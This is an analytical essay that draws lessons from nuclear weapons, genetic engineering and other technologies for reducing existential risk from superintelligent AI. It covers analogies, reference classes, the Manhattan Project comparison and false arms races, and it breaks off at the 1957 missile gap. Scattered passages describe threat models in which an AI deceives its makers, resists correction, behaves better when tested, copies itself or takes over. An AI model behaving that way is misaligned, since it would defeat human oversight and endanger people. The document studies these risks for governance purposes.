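# Lessons from nuclear weapons, biotechnology and other powerful technologies for reducing existential risk from superintelligent AI

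## The strategic problem and the histories used to think about it

People planning for superintelligent AI, meaning AI that would outperform the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work, rely heavily on the history of earlier dangerous technologies, especially nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. Nobody is known to have built such an AI, so there is no direct record of how governments and companies behave around one. The history of the older technologies includes races, secrecy, halts to research, treaties and inspections, some of which worked much better than others.

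The nuclear comparison is the most common. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, was a precedent for regulating AI (Elisabeth Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*). Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ greatly, because it gives analysts concepts for thinking about rivalry, helps them avoid approaches that failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss.

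*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, gives three reasons for comparing AI to nuclear weapons: the stakes are comparable, nuclear arms control is the longest record of hostile superpowers building agreements they could verify, and AI researchers already share some intuitions about deterrence. The third reason is about the paper's audience and would hold even if the two technologies had little in common.

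### Superintelligence and existential risk

A superintelligence is an AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. *Hyper intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, gives a stricter and widely cited definition, in which the system must greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The words "virtually all" exclude a program that beats everyone at chess but can do little else. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, distinguishes three forms: quality superintelligence (better thinking), speed superintelligence (much faster thinking) and collective superintelligence (many minds working together). A single AI project could produce a mixture of these, since developers can run many copies of one model at once.

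AI research belongs in the definition because a system that is good at it could help build its successor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops the next system with no human involvement. Nobody has reported that full loop, but parts of it are visible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews,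 and the gap between it and 1.9 is a reason not to treat individual productivity as a measure of overall progress.

Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster.

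An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a hundred million people would fall outside the definition if the survivors could rebuild, while a permanent tyranny could meet it with far fewer deaths. Trial and error made aircraft and electricity safer, but it cannot be the only method for reducing existential risk, because humanity would not get a second attempt after a failure.

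People disagree sharply about how likely AI is to cause such an outcome. Hundreds of AI and policy experts signed a statement that ranked control of AI alongside the prevention of nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Röhrlich cites the objection that there is no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI comparable to that of nuclear weapons. Hinton's figure is a personal judgement, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. The same lack of past cases prevents sceptics from showing that the risk is negligible.

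### What it means to train a model

Most leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights are close to random when training starts. The developer feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For a language model, the basic target is the next fragment of text. After a vast number of adjustments, the network can produce essays, computer code and mathematics, though no programmer wrote explicit rules for them. This helps explain why developers can build a capable model without understanding its inner workings well.

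Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. Analysts measure it by counting arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, describes a main training stage that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Further training then shapes the model for particular uses, often by rewarding good answers. Many recent models also use extra compute on each question to work through intermediate steps before they reply.

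Although training is expensive, the finished model is a set of numbers, called weights, stored in computer files. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and needs only enough chips to run it. A developer that publishes the weights cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Distillation is a cheaper route, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing stronger model, it spreads capabilities without advancing the most capable models.

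### Two routes to catastrophe

The first route is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report* says that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. The evidence is less settled in biology. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. But it remains unclear how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds novices back.

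The second route is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Training that rewards high scores may produce a system that pursues them in ways its makers never wanted, including deception, and a sufficiently capable system could resist correction. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use. Some experts are more worried after a year in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues that the risk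 of an AI takeover is exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

Misuse and loss of control call for different defences, which can conflict. Keeping model weights in few hands helps against misuse but does much less against loss of control, because the accident may happen inside the most careful and best-guarded laboratory, and secrecy there may keep outsiders from noticing. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, treats both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as problems that careful developers can make very small, and he has an interest in that being true. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* takes a somewhat different position, arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose aims match human intentions, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. It proposes evolving limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence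 may become.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Private companies build the leading AI systems, and no developer has a long lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives Amodei's estimate that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Most information about the risks comes from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. On 29 September, executives of the largest firms signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. A few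 jurisdictions have begun to write some safety practices into law. At the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, responded by calling for compulsory licensing and a halt to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic have each voluntarily held back some training this year, but both intend to keep building more capable systems.

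### The science behind the older cases

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron, one of the particles in a nucleus, strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones and release energy and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission causes *k* others on average, one initial fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th generation. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. A power reactor runs steadily at *k* = 1, and its operators adjust the reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons. In a bomb, *k* is well above 1. In the idealised case of *k* = 2, eighty doublings split roughly a kilogram of uranium-235 in about a millionth of a second.

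The main difficulty in building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the material. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Industrial plants enrich uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, typically to 3–5% for power reactors and to around 90% for weapons. The other bomb material, plutonium, is extremely rare in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the intensely radioactive used fuel. Producing either material requires large, specialised facilities.

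*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. The contrast is strongest for models that have already been trained. Training a new frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, still takes an enormous number of chips, although distillation and methods for spreading training across several sites are loosening that constraint.

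Reactor physics has also entered the AI debate as a metaphor. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’* reports that Amodei proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable one, and likened the delay to a control rod. The metaphor conveys a feedback loop that people can damp. It can also suggest more precision than exists, since reactor engineers can measure *k* and nobody has an equally dependable measure for AI research.

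DNA carries a cell's hereditary instructions, and recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points with one kind of enzyme, join the pieces with another, and put the result into a bacterium, often on a small ring of DNA called a plasmid. When the bacterium divides, it copies the new genes along with its own. Bacteria can make human insulin this way. The early fear was that a laboratory might give a common gut bacterium genes from a tumour virus, or resistance to antibiotics, and then let it escape. An organism that reproduces can spread without further help from its maker, and in that respect the biological cases may resemble loss of control over AI more than the bomb does.

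### The cases, by date

- 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, find the chemical evidence of uranium fission, which Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explain.
- 1945: The United States tests the first atomic bomb in July and drops two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.
- 1946: The United States and the Soviet Union put forward rival plans for international control of atomic energy and fail to agree.
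- 1957: Governments establish the IAEA to promote civil nuclear energy and check that countries do not divert it to weapons.
- 1968: The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature; members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all members promise to pursue disarmament talks.
- 1972: The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons but creates no inspectorate, opens for signature.
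- 1975: Scientists meet at Asilomar in California and agree on conditions for resuming recombinant DNA experiments.
- 1987: Governments sign the Montreal Protocol to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.
- 2014: The US government pauses funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which could make dangerous viruses more harmful or easier to transmit.
- 2024: A group of scientists warns against creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, against which immune systems might have little defence.

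Fission went from a laboratory finding to a weapon in less than seven years, and the IAEA was founded twelve years after that. The agency grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953, which Röhrlich describes as partly an effort to limit the spread of weapons and partly a bid to legitimise nuclear technology and shape the new world order. Governments adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most secure.

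### The decisions a strategy has to make

A government or company drawing up a strategy for superintelligence faces a series of choices, and different parts of the record bear on each.

1. Which historical cases apply to AI at all. States held the dangerous nuclear technologies of the 1950s, for instance, while companies lead in AI.
2. Whether rivals are really racing. The United States began its wartime bomb project out of fear that Germany would get there first, so the project offers a test of how well such fears match the facts.
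3. What to publish and what to protect. Physicists argued over this within months of the discovery of fission, and biologists have had the same argument about dangerous viruses. AI developers have to decide about research findings as well as weights.
4. Whether to pause some kinds of research, and on what terms to resume. Asilomar, the gain-of-function pause and the mirror-life warning are the main precedents.
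5. How much proof of safety to demand before a dangerous step. Before the 1945 test, physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere.
6. What form of international control rivals would accept, a question on which the talks of 1946 failed and the Montreal Protocol succeeded.
7. Which physical inputs to control, and how to check that others comply. Inspectors can count uranium and plutonium; for AI the nearest equivalent is probably chips.
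8. How to reduce danger between rivals who have no treaty. The Cold War left a stock of methods, from deterrence to emergency hotlines, and the United States and China have now opened a dialogue on AI.
9. When to act, and how to keep restraint in place once alarm fades. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the first half of this problem the "evidence dilemma": early measures may prove useless or harmful, and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed to the danger itself.

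## Testing whether a historical case applies to AI

Supporters of almost any AI policy can find a precedent for it. People who want an international inspectorate cite the IAEA, and people who want a pause cite the halt to genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, chose his four cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy them. Anyone judging such proposals can test each comparison in five steps. Vermeer's account of American export controls on encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, provides a short example.

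1. State the claim that the case is meant to support. Here it might be that export controls can keep powerful AI models away from dangerous users, because the United States once restricted encryption software in the same way.
2. Name the mechanism that produced the historical result. The controls worked at first because officials had persuaded academics and companies that national security was at stake. That support collapsed in the 1990s, once banks and online shops needed encryption to do business.
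3. Check whether AI has the features that the mechanism needs. Commercial demand for AI is already very large, and users can copy a published model as easily as they copied encryption code.
4. Look for cases that ended differently. Controls on nuclear materials have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states far below what officials feared in the 1960s, so export restrictions do not always fail.
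5. Say how much of the conclusion survives. The encryption case counts against trying to restrict models after their release. It has much less bearing on AI chips, which are physical goods. Vermeer also thinks the controls very likely did limit the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although the most motivated users got hold of it anyway.

Many weak comparisons fail at the second step because the person making them lists resemblances without explaining what caused the outcome. For example, AI and nuclear weapons both grew out of fast-moving science, but that resemblance alone doesn't support any conclusion about treaties.

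### How far the nuclear comparison can be defended

Hatz found the 43 works in her review by searching academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for keywords, and then searching the reference lists of the works she had selected. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She excluded works that discussed the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations. These rules suit a review of lessons, but they probably also excluded work by some scholars who examined the comparison and found nothing to learn from it. The review is therefore better evidence of how scholars use the comparison than of whether they should use it.

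The works fall into four problem areas, which draw on different parts of nuclear history:

- Early development and governance, where scholars study the years from the discovery of fission to the first failed attempts at control.
- International security and strategy, where they use Cold War ideas about rivalry and deterrence. One model in this group combines an arms race with a patent race, and finds that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
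- International institutions and agreements, where the IAEA and the arms control treaties are the usual models.
- Domestic safety regulation, where the model is the licensing of nuclear power stations, whose operators must show that certain risks stay below a set level.

The "nuclear analogy" is therefore several different comparisons. The objection that AI is not a weapon is serious when AI is compared with Cold War strategy, but it has hardly any force when the comparison is with the licensing of nuclear power stations.

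In Hatz's view, nuclear history can supply useful concepts, warnings and radical options for AI even if the two technologies are not closely alike. Deterrence is one such concept. One warning comes from the American plan of 1946 for international control, which failed partly because Soviet leaders saw it as a way to lock in an American lead. International control is also an example of a radical option, and the physicist Niels Bohr made the case for it to both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944.

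Her critics think the differences are too large. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, but see no other important similarities. They argue that enriching uranium to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose, whereas the same AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist design a nerve agent. AI is also far less centralised. In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that the comparison raises false hopes of stopping the spread of models and draws attention to weapons and away from AI's economic uses.

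Some of this criticism overstates how clear the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, points out that most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay. Governments drew it through years of political, legal and technical negotiation. The lack of an obvious line for AI today is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, though someone would still have to draw one.

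Hatz's defence is stronger for some uses of history than for others. Deterrence can be a useful idea even if AI turns out to lack the conditions for it, because analysts can use it to work out which conditions to look for. Bohr's example shows that leaders will sometimes listen to a radical proposal, though it is no evidence that they will adopt one. Warnings depend more on similarity between the cases than Hatz allows. The failure of 1946 is a warning about AI only if today's governments would react to a rival's permanent lead as Stalin's did. That seems likely, but analysts still have to check it, as they would any other claim about similarity.

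### Differences between AI and the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied attempts to control nuclear technology between 1943 and 1951. They chose the period because policymakers took the technology's power seriously from the start, many influential people saw it as an existential risk, and great powers discussed how to avoid an arms race. They also listed the ways the period is a poor guide to AI.

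| Feature | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Governments guarded the technology, though much of the basic science was public | Knowledge is more public and more international |
| Economic role | Uncertain value, with only a few sites in operation | Already in wide use, with lower barriers to entry |
| Visibility of the danger | Easy to understand | Accident risks are subtle, depend on theory or sound fantastic |
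| Difficulty of safety | Bombs and reactors do not adapt | Systems are adaptive and intelligent |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect tests and missile deployments | Developments are harder to observe, and controls would disrupt more industry |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack | No obvious plateau |

The circumstances also differed. The bomb arrived at the end of a catastrophic war, and everyone had seen what it did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The negotiating governments had just been allies, but they had incompatible political systems and knew less about each other than great powers do today.

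Parts of this 2021 list are out of date. Leading AI companies now keep many of their methods and weights secret, and few organisations can afford to develop a frontier model from scratch. AI has moved closer to the nuclear case on secrecy and barriers to entry, but not on private ownership. An analyst therefore has to repeat the third step of the procedure as AI changes, and Hatz suspects that the most relevant comparison may change faster than scholars can study it.

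Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the 1940s are a sample of one ("n=1"), and that a single large shock, such as the death of a leader, might have changed the outcome. They advise readers to study how the people involved handled information, formed beliefs and chose strategies, rather than rely mainly on the outcome. A single negotiation contains hundreds of examples of this. But their evidence on such behavior is uneven, because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

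The difference that matters most for superintelligence is that it would be an adaptive, intelligent system. A bomb can explode by accident, but it has no goals and will not try to get past its guards, copy itself or behave better during inspections. A superintelligence with aims its makers did not intend might do all three.

This affects some nuclear lessons much more than others. Findings about how governments bargain, conceal and mistrust one another should still apply, because people will still run the governments. Methods for handling the weapon itself transfer less well, because a superintelligent AI could make plans of its own. Nuclear custody assumes that threats come from thieves, saboteurs and careless staff, and nuclear testing works because uranium behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Deterrence assumes that whoever builds a weapon controls it, but a government that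 races to build superintelligence and then loses control of it gains nothing. An escaped virus is a closer comparison because it is also outside human control, though it cannot plan.

### Several histories instead of one

Comparing several cases avoids relying on a single one. Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by asking whether each had four features that affect how governments can control it. He assessed genetic engineering as it was at the time of the Asilomar conference.

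| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civil and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

His recommendation depends on how AI develops. If it poses serious risks, takes large resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, an international structure like the nuclear one may fit. AI with minimal risks could follow the internet's model, in which engineers and companies wrote most of the standards. For AI that is dangerous but takes few resources to obtain, he suggests norms like those biologists developed among themselves. He warns against repeating the approach to encryption, which lost American software firms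 customers and left behind weak versions of the software that still caused security holes decades later.

One AI system can pass through several of these categories. A frontier model is fairly similar to nuclear technology while it is being trained, because training requires a huge, conspicuous stock of chips. If the developer then publishes the weights, the model immediately becomes more like encryption software.

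Vermeer's table is a good way to organise the question, but four cases are too few to show which feature mattered most, since four yes-or-no features allow sixteen combinations. Nuclear technology is the only case with a "yes" in every row, so the table cannot show whether non-proliferation owed its partial success to physical materials, high costs, widely shared fear or all of them together.

### Missing cases and hindsight

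Adding cases helps only if the historical record is a fair sample, and there are reasons to think it is not. Whether a case is recorded can depend on how it turned out, which creates selection bias. Histories include nuclear accidents but usually omit the ones that careful engineers prevented, because nobody can be sure those would have happened. This makes precautions look less useful than they were. People also forget technologies that caused worry for a year and then proved harmless, which makes past alarms look more accurate than they were.

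Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that it handles extinction risks well, because only a civilisation that has survived can study its own record. Suppose a civilisation develops ten technologies, each with a 10% risk of causing its extinction. It has roughly a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving all ten. If it does, its scholars will find no extinctions in its history, just as they would if the technologies had carried no risk.

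Hindsight bias is the tendency to see what happened as inevitable. President Kennedy warned in the 1960s that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and Röhrlich reports that several founders of the nuclear order believed they could not prevent the weapons from spreading. Vermeer counts ten countries that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later gave them up. Someone who knows this may conclude that the spread was always manageable. Analysts can correct for some of this bias by reading what informed people predicted at the time.

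### How the choice of comparison changes the odds

A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new event. To estimate the chance that a treaty will one day forbid most countries from possessing superintelligence, for example, one would naturally count how many other technologies have been restricted in this way. Because there are so few cases, the raw proportion can be an implausible 0% or 100%. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by estimating the chance as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of cases and *s* is the number in which the event occurred.

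| Reference class | Cases | Treaties | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Weapons more broadly | The same, plus machine guns, submarines, bomber aircraft and cyberweapons | 3 of 7 | 44% |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam power, electricity, computers and the internet | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| All feared technologies | Everything above, plus recombinant DNA, strong encryption and heritable human gene editing | 3 of 14 | 25% |

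The estimate ranges from 17% to 80% depending on which cases are listed, even though the evidence about AI is the same. These lists are only illustrations, and adding landmines, which most countries have agreed to ban, would change the numbers again. The rule also wrongly treats the cases as independent, when diplomats who negotiate one ban learn from the previous one.

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) treats the problem as less serious. The paper defends the doomsday argument, which estimates how many people will ever live from one person's place in the order of births. It gives the example of someone born at about 56° north, who belongs to many groups. In each group, the number of people born further south is a reasonable guide to the number born further north. The estimates differ because the groups differ, and the paper considers this harmless as long as nobody has chosen the groups in a biased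 way.

That reasoning is less reassuring for a strategist, who needs a single answer for AI and must decide which group it belongs to. The warning about bias still applies, because people can define groups only by landmarks they have already passed, and AI may be approaching one they cannot yet see.

The mechanism from the second step of the procedure is the best guide to choosing a class. Governments accepted the bans on biological and chemical weapons partly because they could give up the weapons and keep the industries behind them. The weapons class is informative if governments could also forbid superintelligence and keep most of the benefits of weaker AI. Otherwise, the record of electricity and computers is a better guide.

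### The case for electricity and the internet

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, prefer to compare AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

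Narayanan and Kapoor start by separating the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from their slow adoption by people and organisations. Electricity is their main example. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar lag with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

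They also argue that AI accidents are better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. A reactor accident mostly harms the country that allowed it, and governments never raced to build unsafe reactors as they raced to build bombs. They call the risk of an AI catastrophically pursuing the wrong aims "speculative", meaning that researchers do not yet know whether it is above zero. They expect developers to catch such systems in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusts them with important decisions.

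The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained the most power from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the whole economy, and that inventing them first mattered less. A government that accepted this would worry less about which laboratory is a few months ahead and more about training engineers. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* also covers armed forces' adoption of electricity, alongside nuclear arms control.

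Critics of the normal-technology view dispute both its timing and its scale. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay by oliviahelens, argues that a transformation can arrive slowly and still differ in kind from earlier ones, and that social media and smartphones, which took off in years instead of decades, are fairer comparisons than the personal computer. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscle, people could move to mental work, but it is unclear what they would move to if AI took over that too.

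The main dispute is about where the danger arises. Narayanan and Kapoor think it arises mostly in deployment, which customers, regulators and habit all slow down. These do little to slow what happens inside an AI company. A developer that uses AI to build better AI, as METR found at Anthropic, does not have to wait for factories to reorganise, and a loss of control might not stay local. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar limit for misuse. In a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They expect attempts to withhold dangerous capabilities to gain only a few months, so they favour resilience to misuse, such as finding software flaws early and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

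The spread of electricity is therefore a good guide to how quickly AI will change ordinary businesses, but a poor guide to what happens if a laboratory builds a system that can outthink its staff. Such a system could do research and resist correction, which electricity cannot do.

### A worked example: "AI needs a Manhattan Project"

The most common version of the claim is that the US government should run a crash programme to build superintelligence before its rivals do, because such a programme produced the atomic bomb in under four years.

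The Manhattan Project relied on government funding for a huge industrial effort with no commercial market. The government backed several methods of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. It also had wartime authority over labour and supplies, and a precise goal. The next step is to check whether AI today has similar needs.

Contrary to what the slogan suggests, planned spending on AI already exceeds what the Manhattan Project cost. The Congressional Research Service (2009), which advises the US Congress, put the project's cost at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years. After inflation of about half since then, that is a little over $30 billion today. In its peak year the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the planned spending of Stargate, a private consortium that includes OpenAI and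 SoftBank, at $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year on average. That is also about 0.4% of today's US GDP, so a single private venture intends to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy for four years in a row. Stargate and similar programmes have together committed high hundreds of billions of dollars over five years. Companies may cut these commitments, and much of the computing power will serve customers instead of training new models. Even so, AI does not appear to be short of money. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the costs have priced out universities and nearly all companies, but not the largest technology firms, their AI partners and their Chinese equivalents.

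The Manhattan Project's staffing figures are easy to misread. The National Park Service counts over 500,000 contributors, while the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the direct staff at just over 125,000 at the peak. The figures differ because turnover was high. Most of these people built and ran factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, at $1.19 billion by the end of 1945, not adjusted for inflation. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, accounted for about 4% of total spending and employed a few thousand people at most. A leading AI company has thousands of employees, so it is closer in size to Los Alamos than to the whole project. The counterparts of Oak Ridge are chip factories and data centres, which private investors are already paying for.

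AI differs from the atomic bomb project in who owns it. The US government owned the bomb project and hired companies as contractors, so it could set the secrecy rules, choose the pace and stop the work. Today competing companies have the expertise, so a national AI project would have to take them over or coordinate them. That might be worth doing to improve security or make a halt possible. But these are arguments about who should control AI, and the speed of the bomb project doesn't support them.

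The Manhattan Project and a project to build superintelligence differ even more in their end points. The first bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, which showed that the design worked. Nobody has an equivalent test for superintelligence. Developers could build an extremely capable system and remain unsure whether it was safe, particularly if it could tell when they were testing it. If the goal is simply to stay ahead of China, the project has no end point.

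The Apollo programme cost more than four times as much as the bomb, took about the same share of GDP at its peak, and also succeeded at a clearly defined task. American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s received $118 billion over 35 years, in 2008 dollars. It had no single end point, its products had to sell in a market, and it has no achievement comparable to the bomb or the moon landing. Germany and Japan also had state bomb programmes, and neither got far, so government ownership and fear of a rival were clearly not enough for success.

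The Manhattan Project supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that a rich state can solve a well-defined engineering problem quickly if it concentrates money and talent on it. That could justify a crash programme to protect model weights from theft or to develop hardware for checking compliance with a treaty, since engineers could specify and test both. It does not justify a crash programme to build superintelligence, which would also carry dangers that the comparison leaves out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers such a project very dangerous and unlikely to achieve its aims, partly because other countries would see it as a weapons programme. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) is more open to a government-led effort but warns against repeating the Manhattan Project's poor intelligence about its rivals. Several of the project's scientists later blamed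 that poor intelligence for its lack of caution.

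## Finding out whether there really is a race

A government that thinks a rival is close to building superintelligence has a strong reason to hurry and to accept risks it would otherwise refuse. That belief can be wrong. At least twice in the twentieth century, the United States ran an expensive weapons race against an opponent that had barely started, and both times it continued the work after officials learned this.

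### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The letter warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The alarm was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered fission and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. But this evidence concerned Germany's ability and interest, and could not show whether Germany would pay for an industrial programme.

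*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay on what AI researchers can learn from past mistakes about whether there was a race, dates Germany's decision not to build an atomic bomb to June 1942. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the workers and raw materials. A small research effort continued. The United States began building its bomb factories at about this time, so it spent nearly the whole industrial phase of the Manhattan Project racing a country that was no longer trying to build a bomb.

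The Allies were slow to find out how far Germany had got towards an atomic bomb. The Alsos mission, an American team of soldiers and scientists, followed the armies across Europe to investigate. In November 1944 it captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had not even achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had managed two years before.

By then the project had other purposes. The war with Japan was not over, the factories were nearly finished, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was already thinking about the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, learned from a British colleague in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign. Belfield quotes an account in which the authorities threatened him with deportation to stop him telling colleagues why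 he had left. But a reader of the essay pointed out that the other scientists had access to the same information, so ignorance alone cannot explain why they stayed. Belfield replied that stopping such a project is probably harder than never starting it.

Starting the project was not necessarily a mistake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) calls the scientists "surely right" to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. Even a modest chance of a Nazi monopoly justified a great deal of effort. The clearer failure was that nobody had made the project conditional on its original reason, so learning that the reason had gone changed almost nothing. Belfield also suggests that the sprint brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, but that is much less certain because the Cold War might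 soon have prompted a similar sprint anyway.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later a panel advising President Eisenhower warned in the Gaither Report of a "missile gap". The fear was that Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps even 1959, and thousands later in the decade.

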